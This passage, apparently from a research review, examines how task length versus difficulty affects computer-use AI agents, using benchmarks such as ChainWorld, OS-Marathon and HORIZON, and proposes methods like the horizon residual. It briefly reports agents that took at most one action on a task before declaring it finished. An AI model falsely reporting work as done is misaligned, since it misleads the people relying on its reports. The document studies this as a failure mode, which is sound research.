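| Agent S2.5 | 77% | 27% | 32% | 24% |
| Agent S2.5 with demonstration | 95% | 92% | 51% | 42% |

The person entered every attempted course correctly and fell short on level 2 only because the steps ran out. The agent with the demonstration correctly entered 96% of the courses it attempted on level 1 and 82% on level 2. If its accuracy had stayed at 96%, it would still have correctly entered only about half of the level 2 courses, so most of the decline came from courses it never reached.

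A higher step limit might not have helped much. In its last 50 steps on level 2, the agent reached only another 3% of the courses, down from 12% in the previous 50. Most of its runs had probably ended or stalled by then. Wu and colleagues report that agents typically stop after the first few items. This failure depends directly on the number of items, because an agent that tends to stop after ten can finish a ten-item task but not a thirty-item one, however accurate it is. However, with only four tasks at each level and a harder layout on level 2, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

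Repetitive tasks also contain work that the agent does only once. It has to find out at the start what the form requires and which documents to use, and some spreadsheets need totals at the end. Poor planning clearly hurt the agent on the expense websites, where it filled in entries for 60% of the receipts but got only 5% entirely right. In one run, it started uploading files without reading the receipts, then entered the current date instead of the receipt's date. With the demonstration, it filled in 65% and got 37.5% right. The demonstration came with a prompt that told the agent to keep count of the items and list the data it had found, so some of the gain may have come from better record-keeping.

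The results for the work at the end of the task are harder to interpret. The agent never filled in the spreadsheet totals correctly, while the person always did within 200 steps. Wu and colleagues think the agent failed because it hadn't finished the earlier entries, so the totals themselves may not be difficult. Work that an agent does only once per task would also lower success at every length, but it would make the decline steeper only if planning or adding up became harder with more items.

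Spreadsheet items weren't fully independent either. The agent sometimes typed in the wrong mode and wiped cells that already held data, and it damaged fixed parts of the sheet in three of eight tasks. When a task has more items, such a mistake can destroy more completed work.

The human results on the expense websites are close to what pure compounding would produce. The person entered 95% of the receipts correctly, so under the pⁿ model, 77% of five-receipt reports should be error-free. Six of the eight reports (75%) had no errors.

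### Joining OSWorld tasks

*ChainWorld* (Siu, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) joins OSWorld tasks into 347 chains of two to four tasks and keeps each task's original check. Of the experiments on lengthened tasks, this is the closest to a direct test of length on a desktop computer, because agents can also attempt each task in a chain separately.

OSWorld tasks can't be chained arbitrarily, because many need a machine set up in a particular way, and an earlier task may delete a file or close a program that a later one needs. Siu and colleagues therefore scored ordered pairs of tasks on whether the second would still work after the first. They searched these pairs for possible chains, then checked each whole chain for conflicts. Claude Opus 4.7 checked 389 chains for whether one person could plausibly have asked for all the tasks, and rejected 9.

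AgentSynth, a system from 2025, makes long tasks by having a language model propose a subtask, carry it out and build the next one on the result. That makes it easy to produce many tasks, but the subtasks are new, so they don't come with OSWorld's existing checks and scores.

Siu and colleagues ran four agents on every chain, once in each of two ways. In one, the agent received all the instructions at the start and had a total of 75 steps times the number of tasks, which it could divide freely among them. In the other, it received one instruction at a time, with up to 75 steps for each. Either way, the agent had to pass every task to complete a chain.

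The best result was 31%, by GPT-5.5 with one instruction at a time. Siu and colleagues emphasise that agents completed far more individual tasks than whole chains, and take this as evidence of a gap between local progress and finishing a longer job. But compounding alone produces such a gap. The expected figures below assume that an agent has the same chance of passing every task in every chain:

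| Agent and instructions | Tasks completed | Chains expected | Chains completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all at once | 49% | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.5, one at a time | 63% | 26% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, all at once | 32% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one at a time | 50% | 14% | 17% |
| Kimi 2.5, all at once | 23% | 2% | 5% |
| Kimi 2.5, one at a time | 41% | 9% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, all at once | 18% | 1% | 3% |
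| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one at a time | 23% | 2% | 2% |

Agents completed about as many chains as expected from their success on the individual tasks, or more. They may have done better than expected because some chains consist mostly of easy tasks. The low completion rates therefore don't show that agents have trouble with chains beyond the difficulty of the tasks in them.

For comparison, the students who completed 72% of OSWorld's tasks in 2024 would be expected to complete about 39% of these chains, even if joining the tasks made none of them harder.

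### Is a task harder inside a chain?

Compounding doesn't explain why agents completed so few of the individual tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 49% or 63% of them, depending on how it received the instructions. If it would have passed many more of them separately, then chaining made them harder.

Siu and colleagues didn't run the tasks separately. They show GPT-5.5's published score on all of OSWorld for context, but say that it isn't a matched comparison. The 347 chains use 189 of the 361 available tasks, and in very different proportions. For example, the prepared machine for the mail program Thunderbird accounts for 20 of the original tasks but 40 chains, while Chrome's accounts for 72 tasks but 27 chains.

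For compounding to explain the results, Claude Opus 4.7's separate success rate would have to be about 45% with all the instructions at once and 54% with one at a time. GPT-5.5's would have to be about 51% and 67%. If the true rates are higher, something other than compounding lowered the agents' success.

They are probably higher, at least for Opus. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 58.1% of OSWorld-Verified with a limit of 50 steps. A newer Claude model with 75 steps per task should do better than that, unless the tasks in the chains are unusually hard. So working in a chain probably makes each task harder to complete, but we can't tell from these results how much harder.

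A few tasks could also have had a large effect on the results. The chains fill 1,056 places from 189 tasks, so each task appears between five and six times on average. If a frequently used task has a faulty check, every chain that contains the task will fail. Siu and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling whole chains, which doesn't account for the tasks that chains share.

### Longer chains

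When given all the instructions at once, Opus completed 17% of the two-task chains and 5% of the four-task chains. Kimi's completion rate fell from 13% to zero. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the two-task chains, 4% of the three-task chains and 13% of the four-task chains.

Under pure compounding, the success rate on four-task chains would be the square of the rate on two-task chains, or about 3% for Opus, 2% for Kimi and 6% for GPT-5.5. Opus and GPT-5.5 did better than this. Kimi completed no four-task chains, only about two fewer than expected. There is no sign in these figures that tasks become harder as a chain grows from two to four.

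The chains of different lengths aren't perfectly matched, which may explain GPT-5.5's odd result. Only 17 of the 94 three-task chains stay within one application, compared with 42 of the 134 four-task chains. The search also produced 148 of the accepted chains by shortening longer candidates that had failed the final check. Siu and colleagues say that chain length alone should not count as a measure of difficulty.

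### All the instructions at once, or one at a time

GPT-5.5 completed twice as many chains when it received one instruction at a time. Opus and Kimi also improved, and chance is unlikely to explain any of the three gains. Gemini showed no clear gain in completed chains.

The tasks and the total number of steps were the same, so required length can't explain the difference. The step limits should have favoured the agents that received everything at once, because they could use steps left over from an easy task on a hard one. A plausible explanation is that a long list of instructions makes it harder to get the details of each task right.

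The two conditions also differed in when the evaluation checked the work. When agents received one instruction at a time, the evaluation checked each task as soon as they finished it, so they lost no credit if a later task undid that work. When they received all the instructions at once, it checked every task at the end. Siu and colleagues filtered out many conflicts between tasks, but an agent can still damage earlier work by mistake.

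The starting screens also differed. When the agent got all the instructions at once, the setup for every task ran at the beginning, so the agent may have faced several open files and programs. When it got them one at a time, each task's setup ran just before the agent began that task, which probably brought the right program to the front. Xie and colleagues found that irrelevant windows could sharply lower an agent's success even on a single task.

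Siu and colleagues also had language models sort 320 failed runs by their main cause:

| Main cause of failure | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Right kind of result, but with wrong details | 72% | 47% |
| Several tasks started and left incomplete | 7% | 22% |
| Almost no effort on later tasks | 1% | 15% |
| Stuck on an early task | 8% | 12% |

A result with wrong details could just as easily come from a single OSWorld task, so these failures fit compounding. In runs where the agent gave up on later tasks, it took at most one action on a new task before declaring it finished. This is good evidence of history dependence, because an agent starting the same task fresh would be unlikely to do that so often.

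With one instruction at a time, giving up accounted for 30% of Gemini's failures and 22% of Opus's, but only 5% of Kimi's and 2% of GPT-5.5's. These shares are approximate because there are only 40 failures for each model in each condition. Because they are shares of failures, a model that makes fewer mistakes of one kind will also show a larger share of the others.

### When one task needs the result of another

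Many real jobs require an agent to carry information from one part to the next. Two phone-based studies compare these tasks with tasks whose parts are independent.

Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, built UI-NEXUS, a benchmark of 100 task templates. An ideal run takes about 14 steps on average. In a subset of the tasks, the researchers compared agents that received the whole instruction with agents that received it in parts, which people had divided in the best way they could. The published percentages fit 20 tasks with independent parts and 15 with linked parts:

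| Agent | Independent: whole instruction | Independent: in parts | Linked: whole instruction | Linked: in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3A (GPT-4o) | 55% | 70% | 60% | 93% |
| Mobile-Agent-v2 (GPT-4o) | 40% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (GPT-4o) | 35% | 45% | 27% | 47% |
| UI-TARS-7B | 10% | 45% | 13% | 80% |

If an agent has to pass all the parts in both conditions, the figures for tasks in parts already include error compounding. The remaining gap is close to what Peng and colleagues measure with the horizon residual. For the three agents based on GPT-4o, the gap is only one to three of the 20 tasks with independent parts, but three to five of the 15 linked tasks.

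Difficulty passing information on may not explain all of the larger gap. When people divided a linked task, they also supplied the information that the next part needed, so the agent no longer had to find it in its own history or work out how to use it. Dividing a linked task therefore removed some of the work, while dividing a task with independent parts only changed how the agent received the instructions.

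The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too. M3A did slightly better on the linked tasks than on the independent ones when it received the whole instruction. Its gap was larger on the linked tasks because it found their parts much easier when it received them separately.

UI-TARS had the largest gap in both groups. It sees only its last five screenshots, and it often switched back and forth between two parts of a task without finishing either. Guo and colleagues stopped each run at roughly twice the number of steps an ideal solution needs, and this limit ended 84% of UI-TARS's runs on the 50 tasks in the benchmark's offline apps. When GPT-4o divided the tasks for it, its success rose to 50% on independent tasks and 73% on linked ones, so the small model could do much of the work but couldn't manage the list of things to do.

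In *MobileWeave*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3-VL-8B on single tasks in simulated phone apps, then selected 253 combined tasks whose parts the trained model could complete reliably. Some combined tasks require the agent to use a value it has just looked up, and others require it to act on an object it has just created.

The model completed about 71% of the combined tasks. Compounding would produce that rate on three-part tasks if the model passed each part 89% of the time. But it completed only 9.2% of attempts on 42 of the tasks, compared with 83.7% on the other 211. Even if a task had four parts and the model passed each one 80% of the time, it should complete the whole task 41% of the time. Combining the parts of those 42 tasks therefore seems to have added a difficulty that the parts don't have separately.

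He and colleagues then added 200 examples of combined tasks to the training:

| Training | 42 tasks the model had rarely completed | Other 211 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks only | 9.2% | 83.7% |
| With 200 examples of independent parts | 40.8% | 88.9% |
| With 200 examples of linked parts | 60.1% | 92.1% |

The researchers chose the 42 tasks because the model had rarely completed them, so some of the improvement could reflect bad luck in the earlier attempts. Luck can't easily explain why linked examples helped more than independent ones, since both models attempted the same tasks. Handling several goals and passing results between them therefore look like partly separate skills. An evaluation that joins only independent tasks would test whether a model can handle several goals, but would largely miss whether it can pass results between them.

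### Inserting steps

Wang and colleagues built HORIZON, a benchmark that makes tasks longer in two ways. Breadth extension joins independent tasks, much as ChainWorld does. Depth extension inserts steps that even an ideal solver can't skip. For example, each extension adds one or two permission checks to an operating-system task, or two or three filters to a database query.

Depth extension ensures that the longer task needs more actions, but it changes more than length. Wang and colleagues define a task's depth as the largest number of decision points on any path through it, and they lengthen tasks by increasing this number. A plain sequence has a depth of 1. A task that requires doing B if A is true, doing C otherwise, and then merging the results has a depth of 3.

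A permission check adds a decision as well as an action, because the agent has to run a command, read the result and choose what to do next. If the agent does worse on the longer task, the extra decision may be the reason. To add only actions, an experimenter would have to insert steps where the next move is obvious, such as confirming a dialog box.

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on more than 700 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot arm. The operating-system tasks use typed commands, so they don't test whether an agent can find controls on a screen. Success fell in all four areas as the researchers lengthened the tasks. It generally held steady or declined slowly at first, then dropped sharply.

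That shape doesn't fit the simplest model of compounding, pⁿ. In that model, each added step lowers the success rate by fewer percentage points than the one before, so the curve is steepest at the beginning. A sharp drop later suggests that the added work was harder, that the accumulated history had begun to hurt performance, or that some extensions added many more steps than others.

The choice of starting tasks could also have produced part of the decline. For websites and operating systems, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5 mini had passed in an earlier run. An agent can pass a task by luck, so its success on these tasks would probably have fallen a little in a new run even if the tasks had not been lengthened.

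Wang and colleagues built each longer set by keeping all the tasks from the level below and adding new ones that take longer. They argue that this keeps adjacent levels comparable. But if the scores cover the whole set, the shorter tasks hide part of the decline. An agent that passes all ten tasks at one level and none of the ten added at the next would score 50% at the higher level, although it failed every longer task.

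Exact success rates are available for the robot arm, so it is possible to compare them with compounding. The expected figures assume that each level adds one part as easy as the task at the shortest level:

| Level | GPT-5 models: actual | GPT-5 models: expected | Claude 4: actual | Claude 4: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | – | 96% | – |
| Second | 41% | 86% | 26% | 93% |
| Third | 26% | 79% | 11% | 89% |
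| Longest | 7% | 74% | 4% | 86% |

Both sets of results are far below what compounding predicts. The averages and the variation between runs are consistent with only nine tasks per level, each run three times, but the gap is much too large to be due to chance.

The likely explanation is that the model writes the robot's whole plan in advance, including the exact position and angle of each gripper, and can't look at the scene while the robot carries it out. If a cube lands slightly out of place, every later movement that depends on it may fail, and the model can't correct the plan. This has little to do with computer use, where most agents see a new screenshot after each step and so have a chance to notice such a mistake.

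### Do lengthened tasks resemble real work?

OSWorld 2.0 excludes tasks lengthened by repetition or by combining unrelated jobs, on the grounds that the stages of real long work depend on one another. Repeating an easy operation a hundred times, for example, wouldn't test whether an agent can reconsider its purchase orders when the manager changes the budget.

ChainWorld's own ratings give this objection some support. Claude Opus 4.7 rated from 1 to 5 how natural each chain seemed as one person's session. The chains averaged 3.4, while 370 long tasks written by people averaged 4.5. Opus had also screened the chains, so its ratings aren't independent, but they suggest that joined tasks often feel like a list of unrelated requests.

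The objection is weaker for OS-Marathon. Entering thirty receipts or a long list of grades is ordinary office work, and people want to hand it over because it is repetitive. METR would count such a job as short because several people could share it. But an employer who gives the whole job to one agent still needs the agent to reach the last receipt, and stopping early was one of the main failures Wu and colleagues saw.

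Some artificiality is also useful in an experiment on length. If the parts are independent, researchers can test each one separately and calculate how often an agent should complete them all. When a later part needs an earlier result, they have to supply a correct version of that result to test the later part by itself. Guo and colleagues did this by hand for the linked tasks in their comparison, which numbered only about 15.

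However, the results from phones suggest a limit to what independent tasks can show. He and colleagues found that a model trained on independent combinations did worse on linked ones than a model trained on linked combinations. An agent that completes every ChainWorld chain could therefore still fail when a figure from one document determines what it should do in the next.

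## How can an evaluation separate length from difficulty?

Researchers can separate length from difficulty by testing each part of a task by itself, or by statistically comparing tasks that differ in length but are otherwise alike. Testing the parts separately requires a correct starting point for each one. The statistical comparison can use existing results, but only if the benchmark has enough tasks that are long and easy or short and hard.

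### The horizon residual

The horizon residual proposed by Peng and colleagues compares an agent's success on a whole task with a prediction based on its success on the parts. The researcher first divides the task into stages, each with a check that shows whether it is complete. The agent attempts each stage many times from a checkpoint, a saved state in which all the earlier stages are correct. Multiplying the stage success rates gives the predicted success rate for the whole task. The same agent then attempts the whole task from beginning to end, and the researcher calculates:

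horizon residual = ln(predicted success / actual success)

In the earlier example of four code repairs, each with an 80% success rate, the predicted 41% and the actual 10% give a residual of ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. A residual of zero means compounding accounts for the whole result. A negative residual means the agent did better than predicted, perhaps because it repaired earlier mistakes.

Harder stages don't raise the residual by themselves. If the later stages of a long task are harder, the agent also fails them more often when it starts from a checkpoint, so the prediction falls too.

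### A hypothetical desktop task

Peng and colleagues designed the method for coding and terminal tasks, and they consider its value elsewhere an open question. A hypothetical office task shows how it could work on a desktop. The agent has to save last month's invoices from a mail program, enter the totals in a spreadsheet, put a chart of them in a report, and email the report as a PDF. Suppose it attempts each stage 100 times from a correct checkpoint and the whole task 100 times:

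| Stage | Success from a checkpoint | Success in full runs that got this far | Part of the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the invoices | 90% | 90 of 100 (90%) | 0 |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | 80% | 70 of 90 (78%) | 0.03 |
| Put the chart in the report | 85% | 42 of 70 (60%) | 0.35 |
| Email the PDF | 95% | 35 of 42 (83%) | 0.13 |
| Whole task | 58% (predicted) | 35 of 100 (35%) | 0.51 |

Each stage's part of the residual is the logarithm of the ratio of its success rate from a checkpoint to its success rate in full runs. Most of the residual appears at the chart stage, but the cause could lie earlier. For example, the agent may sometimes have typed the totals as text instead of numbers. The spreadsheet check would have accepted them because they looked right, but the program would have been unable to plot them.

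The residual can't confirm that explanation, so the researcher would need another experiment. One option is to pause full runs before the chart stage, correct the spreadsheet, and let the agent continue with its history unchanged. If its success at that stage rose from 60% to about 85%, the spreadsheet was probably the problem. If only clearing the history helped, the agent was probably having trouble with the record of its earlier work.

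To make a checkpoint, a person completes the earlier stages correctly, runs the checks and takes a snapshot of the virtual machine. A snapshot that includes the machine's memory restores open windows, unsaved edits and the clipboard. Copying only the files is simpler, but a script then has to reopen the programs, and any unsaved work disappears.

Some of the state lies outside the machine. If the agent sends its email through an outside server, restoring the snapshot doesn't unsend it, so the researcher needs a mail server that can return to its earlier state too. The clock also has to be reset, because "last month" can refer to a different month if the restored machine picks up today's date. *OSWorld 2.0* prepares much of this state for the start of each task, including files, browser tabs, account records and earlier messages on websites it hosts. A researcher would have to save the same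 things between stages, along with any messages due to arrive later.

The researcher also has to choose what history the agent sees at a checkpoint. An empty history tests the stage alone. A record of the earlier stages done correctly is closer to what the agent sees in a full run, and comparing the two conditions shows how much a long history hurts performance even without mistakes.

### What can distort the residual

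The residual depends on where the researcher divides the task. Suppose the office task had only two stages, one ending with the spreadsheet and one with the email. The agent passes the first in 70% of runs. If it passes the second in 75% of runs that start from a correct spreadsheet, the predicted success rate is about 53% and the residual falls from 0.51 to 0.41. If the whole task were a single stage, the residual would be zero by definition. Peng and colleagues recommend trying several reasonable divisions and drawing a conclusion only if the residual has the same sign in all of them.

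Checkpoints can also give the agent information. A finished spreadsheet shows which columns matter, and an instruction to make the chart next shows how to break down the job. An agent that would have misunderstood the whole task gets this help at every stage, which raises the prediction.

A single checkpoint also doesn't cover every valid solution. An agent might give each item on an invoice its own row, while the checkpoint has one row per invoice. Both spreadsheets could be correct, but making the chart from each would take different work. The researcher would need several checkpoints, or a simulation of how the agent moves between possible states.

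Low success rates make the residual unstable. If a task has twenty stages, each with an 80% success rate, the predicted success rate for the whole task is about 1%. In that case, 100 full runs might well include no successes, which would make the residual infinite. Even the four-repair example needs many runs. Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% range of about 0 to 2.8 for 20 attempts at each stage and 20 at the whole task, and about 0.8 to 2.0 for 100 of each.

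None of the nine studies that Peng and colleagues compare carries out the full procedure. SWE-Milestone comes close. Its agents score about 80% or more on software milestones attempted separately, but at most 38% when they build on their own code. An evaluator would still need to multiply the separate scores along each chain of required milestones to get a prediction.

### Varying dependency and difficulty separately

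Researchers can also build tasks in which different kinds of length vary independently of difficulty. Peng and colleagues propose labelling each task with its number of required stages and its dependency depth, which is the number of stages in the longest chain where each stage depends on the one before. Renaming 100 files has 100 stages and a depth of 1. A task has four stages and a depth of 4 if it requires changing a database's structure, then the code that stores the data, then the interface to that code, then the program that uses the interface.

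Their factorial design combines shallow and deep tasks with easier and harder stages. The examples below are theirs. The predictions are illustrative and assume six stages per task, with success rates of 90% on each easier stage and 75% on each harder one.

| | Easier stages | Harder stages |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Independent repairs with tests that point to the fault (53% predicted) | Independent repairs with ambiguous failures (18% predicted) |
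| Deep | A migration with explicit steps and strong checks (53% predicted) | A migration across several modules with little feedback (18% predicted) |

If an agent completed 53% of the shallow tasks with easier stages but only 30% of the deep ones, dependency would have lowered its completion rate by 23 percentage points. Both sets of tasks have the same number of stages and the same measured stage difficulty for this agent, so neither factor could explain the gap. To measure the effect of having more stages, the researcher would also need tasks of different sizes. For example, with three easier stages, the predicted completion rate rises to 73%.

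Two studies of computer use vary difficulty while trying to keep the task the same. In one, *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026), the instructions for generating tasks keep the applications and workflow fixed but add more data and distractors, which are items the agent could confuse with the right ones. The easiest tasks have 2 to 5 distractors and the hardest have 12 to 20. The hardest tasks also have about three times as much relevant data, which could take more actions to enter, so keeping the workflow the same doesn't guarantee the same required length.

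*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tests each browser task in a clean version and an altered one, and records how much the agent's score falls and how much longer people take. The people have already practised the task, so their times mostly exclude learning. If an alteration adds 4 seconds to a 40-second task but halves the agent's score, the extra length is unlikely to explain the drop.

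### Adjusting existing results

For an existing benchmark, researchers can use regression to estimate how success changes with one characteristic while others stay constant. A suitable model would be:

ln(odds of success) = agent's ability − a × ln(actions) − b × applications − c × grounding difficulty

Here, a, b and c are the effects that the regression estimates. A researcher could also add human time.

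Much of the data for OSWorld already exists. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collects results for 82 agents on 361 OSWorld tasks, and OSWorld-Human provides the action counts.

Grounding difficulty is harder to measure. Guan and colleagues measured it for web controls by replaying a person's actions and recording 24 features, such as the size of each target, the space around it and the number of options. The replay opens menus and panels that a screenshot of the starting page would miss. OSWorld-Human leaves out screen coordinates, so someone would have to carry out its solutions again to measure the targets.

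The effect of grounding difficulty also depends on how the agent acts. ComponentBench rates in advance how deeply a control is nested in menus and panels. This rating correlated with failure at 0.41 for agents that clicked by coordinates, but at only 0.05 for agents that could use the page's underlying structure.

Testing 82 agents doesn't make up for a shortage of long tasks, because they all attempted the same set, in which only about 18 tasks need more than 50 actions. A regression that treated the roughly 30,000 results as independent would greatly overstate how much evidence they provide about length.

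### When length and other features rise together

Regression works poorly when two characteristics nearly always rise together, a problem called collinearity. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these results:

| | One application | Several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 32 of 45 (71%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Long | 2 of 5 (40%) | 14 of 45 (31%) |

Long tasks have a success rate about 30 points lower than short tasks that use the same number of applications. Tasks that use several applications have a success rate about 10 points lower than equally long tasks that use one. Length therefore seems to matter three times as much as the number of applications.

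If the agent had passed one more of the long tasks that use one application and one fewer of the short tasks that use several, those two groups would swap results, and the number of applications would seem to matter three times as much as length. Changing two results out of 100 can reverse the conclusion because only ten tasks are either long with one application or short with several.

In some benchmarks, the harder levels differ from the easier ones in more than length. In *NaturalGAIA* (2025), the basic tasks have one or two stages in one or two applications, while the advanced tasks have five to seven stages in up to seven applications. Comparing the levels therefore can't show whether the extra stages or the extra applications make the advanced tasks harder.

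Measurement errors add to the problem. If a researcher measures action counts well and grounding difficulty badly, the regression may attribute part of the effect of that difficulty to length.

Including both action count and human time in a regression makes the result hard to interpret, because total time equals the number of actions times the average time per action. Suppose the regression estimates an effect of −0.1 for the logarithm of actions and −0.6 for the logarithm of total time. Replacing total time with time per action leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but the effect of actions becomes −0.7. The −0.1 is the effect of more actions when total time stays fixed, so the average action must be quicker. The −0.7 is the effect of more actions when the average action takes as long as before, which is closer to what people usually mean by a longer task.

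### Why the agent's own steps are a bad control

Adding the agent's own step count to the regression can hide the effect of required length, because failure can make a run longer.

Suppose an agent completes 60% of 10-step tasks and 13% of 40-step tasks. Its successful runs take exactly the required number of steps, and its failed runs continue to a limit of 100. Every run that reaches 100 steps has therefore failed, and every shorter run has succeeded, regardless of the task's required length. If we compare only runs that reached the limit, or only runs that stopped before it, required length makes no difference to success, even though it caused the whole gap between 60% and 13%.

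With less extreme data, longer tasks could even seem easier when the runs being compared have the same number of steps. A run of 40 steps has gone perfectly if the task needs 40, but has probably gone wrong if the task needs only 10.

The number of steps also depends on the interface. *WeaveBench* (2026) reports that the same model averaged 14.3 calls per OSWorld task when it used commands and 29.0 turns when it used the screen, with similar success rates.

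Cristescu and colleagues suggest that inefficiency accumulates and leads to failure, because Claude took 2.7 times as many steps as people and had lower success rates than other agents. But Claude's failures could equally have caused the extra steps. OpenAI's agent took only 1.6 times as many steps as people, yet its success rates were only slightly higher than Claude's, at 70.3% against 66.7% on simple tasks and 10.5% against 9.5% on complex ones.

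Peng and colleagues describe a similar problem in a coding benchmark. Agents passed none of the 71 runs in which they compressed their history, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused failures, or agents may have needed it mostly in runs that were already going badly.

Comparing runs of the same task avoids differences between tasks, but it can't measure the effect of required length, because that length is the same in every run. *OSWorld-Science* (2026), a benchmark of scientific software, relates success to measurements of each run, with a separate adjustment for every model and task. The adjustment for each task therefore includes any effect of required length.

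### Item response theory

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates a task's difficulty from the results of many agents. In the simplest version, each agent has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty β:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, even if some agents attempted only some of the tasks. METR's time-horizon curve has the same form, but uses the logarithm of the time a human takes as the task's difficulty.

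The fitted difficulty is estimated from success on whole tasks, so it already includes any effect of length. In the null model, success falls from 60% on 10-step tasks to 13% on 40-step tasks, which puts the longer tasks about 2.3 units higher on the difficulty scale even though their steps are no harder. A regression that controlled for this difficulty would therefore remove the length effect it was supposed to measure.

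On software tasks, fitted difficulty and human time are closely related. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) found that a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation on METR's tasks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. The relation doesn't show why the slower tasks are harder, because people also take longer when the steps are difficult.

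They use the same relation to estimate human times for benchmarks that have none. Those estimates can't serve as evidence that agents fail more on longer tasks, because the relation assigns longer times to tasks that agents fail more often.

Fitted difficulty also reflects faults in the task and how familiar agents are with it. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) discusses a software repair task whose instructions left out necessary information. Agents completed it only 9% of the time, and its fitted difficulty was far higher than its description suggested.

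Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty from the descriptions of 5,230 tasks in 17 benchmarks, before any agent attempted them. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.399 with fitted difficulty. The correlation was 0.225 on benchmarks left out of the training data. The amount of text alone gave a correlation of about 0.1, but a long description doesn't necessarily mean a long task. The benchmarks include web navigation but not OSWorld.

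A control for difficulty that didn't depend on agents' results would be useful, but these predictions are too weak to be one. They are also meant to predict the difficulty of whole tasks, which includes the effect of length.

For computer use, Krsteski and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to a group of four benchmarks, with OSWorld supplying 361 of the 850 tasks. They used it to compare AI models' abilities and didn't relate difficulty to task length. Their method leaves out any task that every AI model passed or every one failed, which could be a serious problem for a study of length. The four AI models with OSWorld 2.0 results broken down by task length all failed the 17 longest tasks, so a fit to those results would leave out all 17.

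Item response theory would be more useful if researchers applied it to the stages of a task. When many agents attempt a stage from the same correct checkpoint, its fitted difficulty isn't affected by errors compounding across stages or by the agents' own earlier mistakes. Researchers could then compare short and long tasks whose stages are equally difficult.

### What a benchmark would need to publish

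For other researchers to make these comparisons, a benchmark would have to publish more than scores and recordings of runs:

| Data | Use |
|---|---|
| The result of every run, with its budget and reason for stopping | Estimate each task's success rate and find runs that the limits cut off |
| Reference solutions and the rules for counting actions | Measure required length in the same way for every task |
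| Each person's time, experience and result | Separate slow work from unfamiliar software and failed attempts |
| The size, spacing and surroundings of each control in the reference solution | Adjust for grounding difficulty |
| Stages, their checks and which stages depend on which | Count the stages and calculate dependency depth |
| Restorable checkpoints, with the instructions and history given to the agent | Measure each stage separately and repair earlier mistakes |
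| Results for each stage, including the number of attempts | Predict whole-task success and estimate the uncertainty |
| Error rates for the checks | Estimate how much of a gap comes from scoring |

*OSWorld 2.0* provides human times and recordings of agents' runs, but its checks don't divide tasks into stages. They apply to the final state in no fixed order, so that agents can take different routes. To divide the tasks into stages, someone would have to group the checks, add new ones for intermediate results, and decide which stages depend on earlier ones.

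The runs would also take a lot of computer time. OpenAI reports a time of about 40 minutes per run for GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, 100 full runs of one OSWorld 2.0 task would take about 67 hours, and 100 attempts at every stage could take about as long again. A study of the average gap across a benchmark could use fewer runs of each task, because random errors in the predictions partly cancel out over many tasks. Publishing the checkpoints would also let several research groups divide the runs among them.
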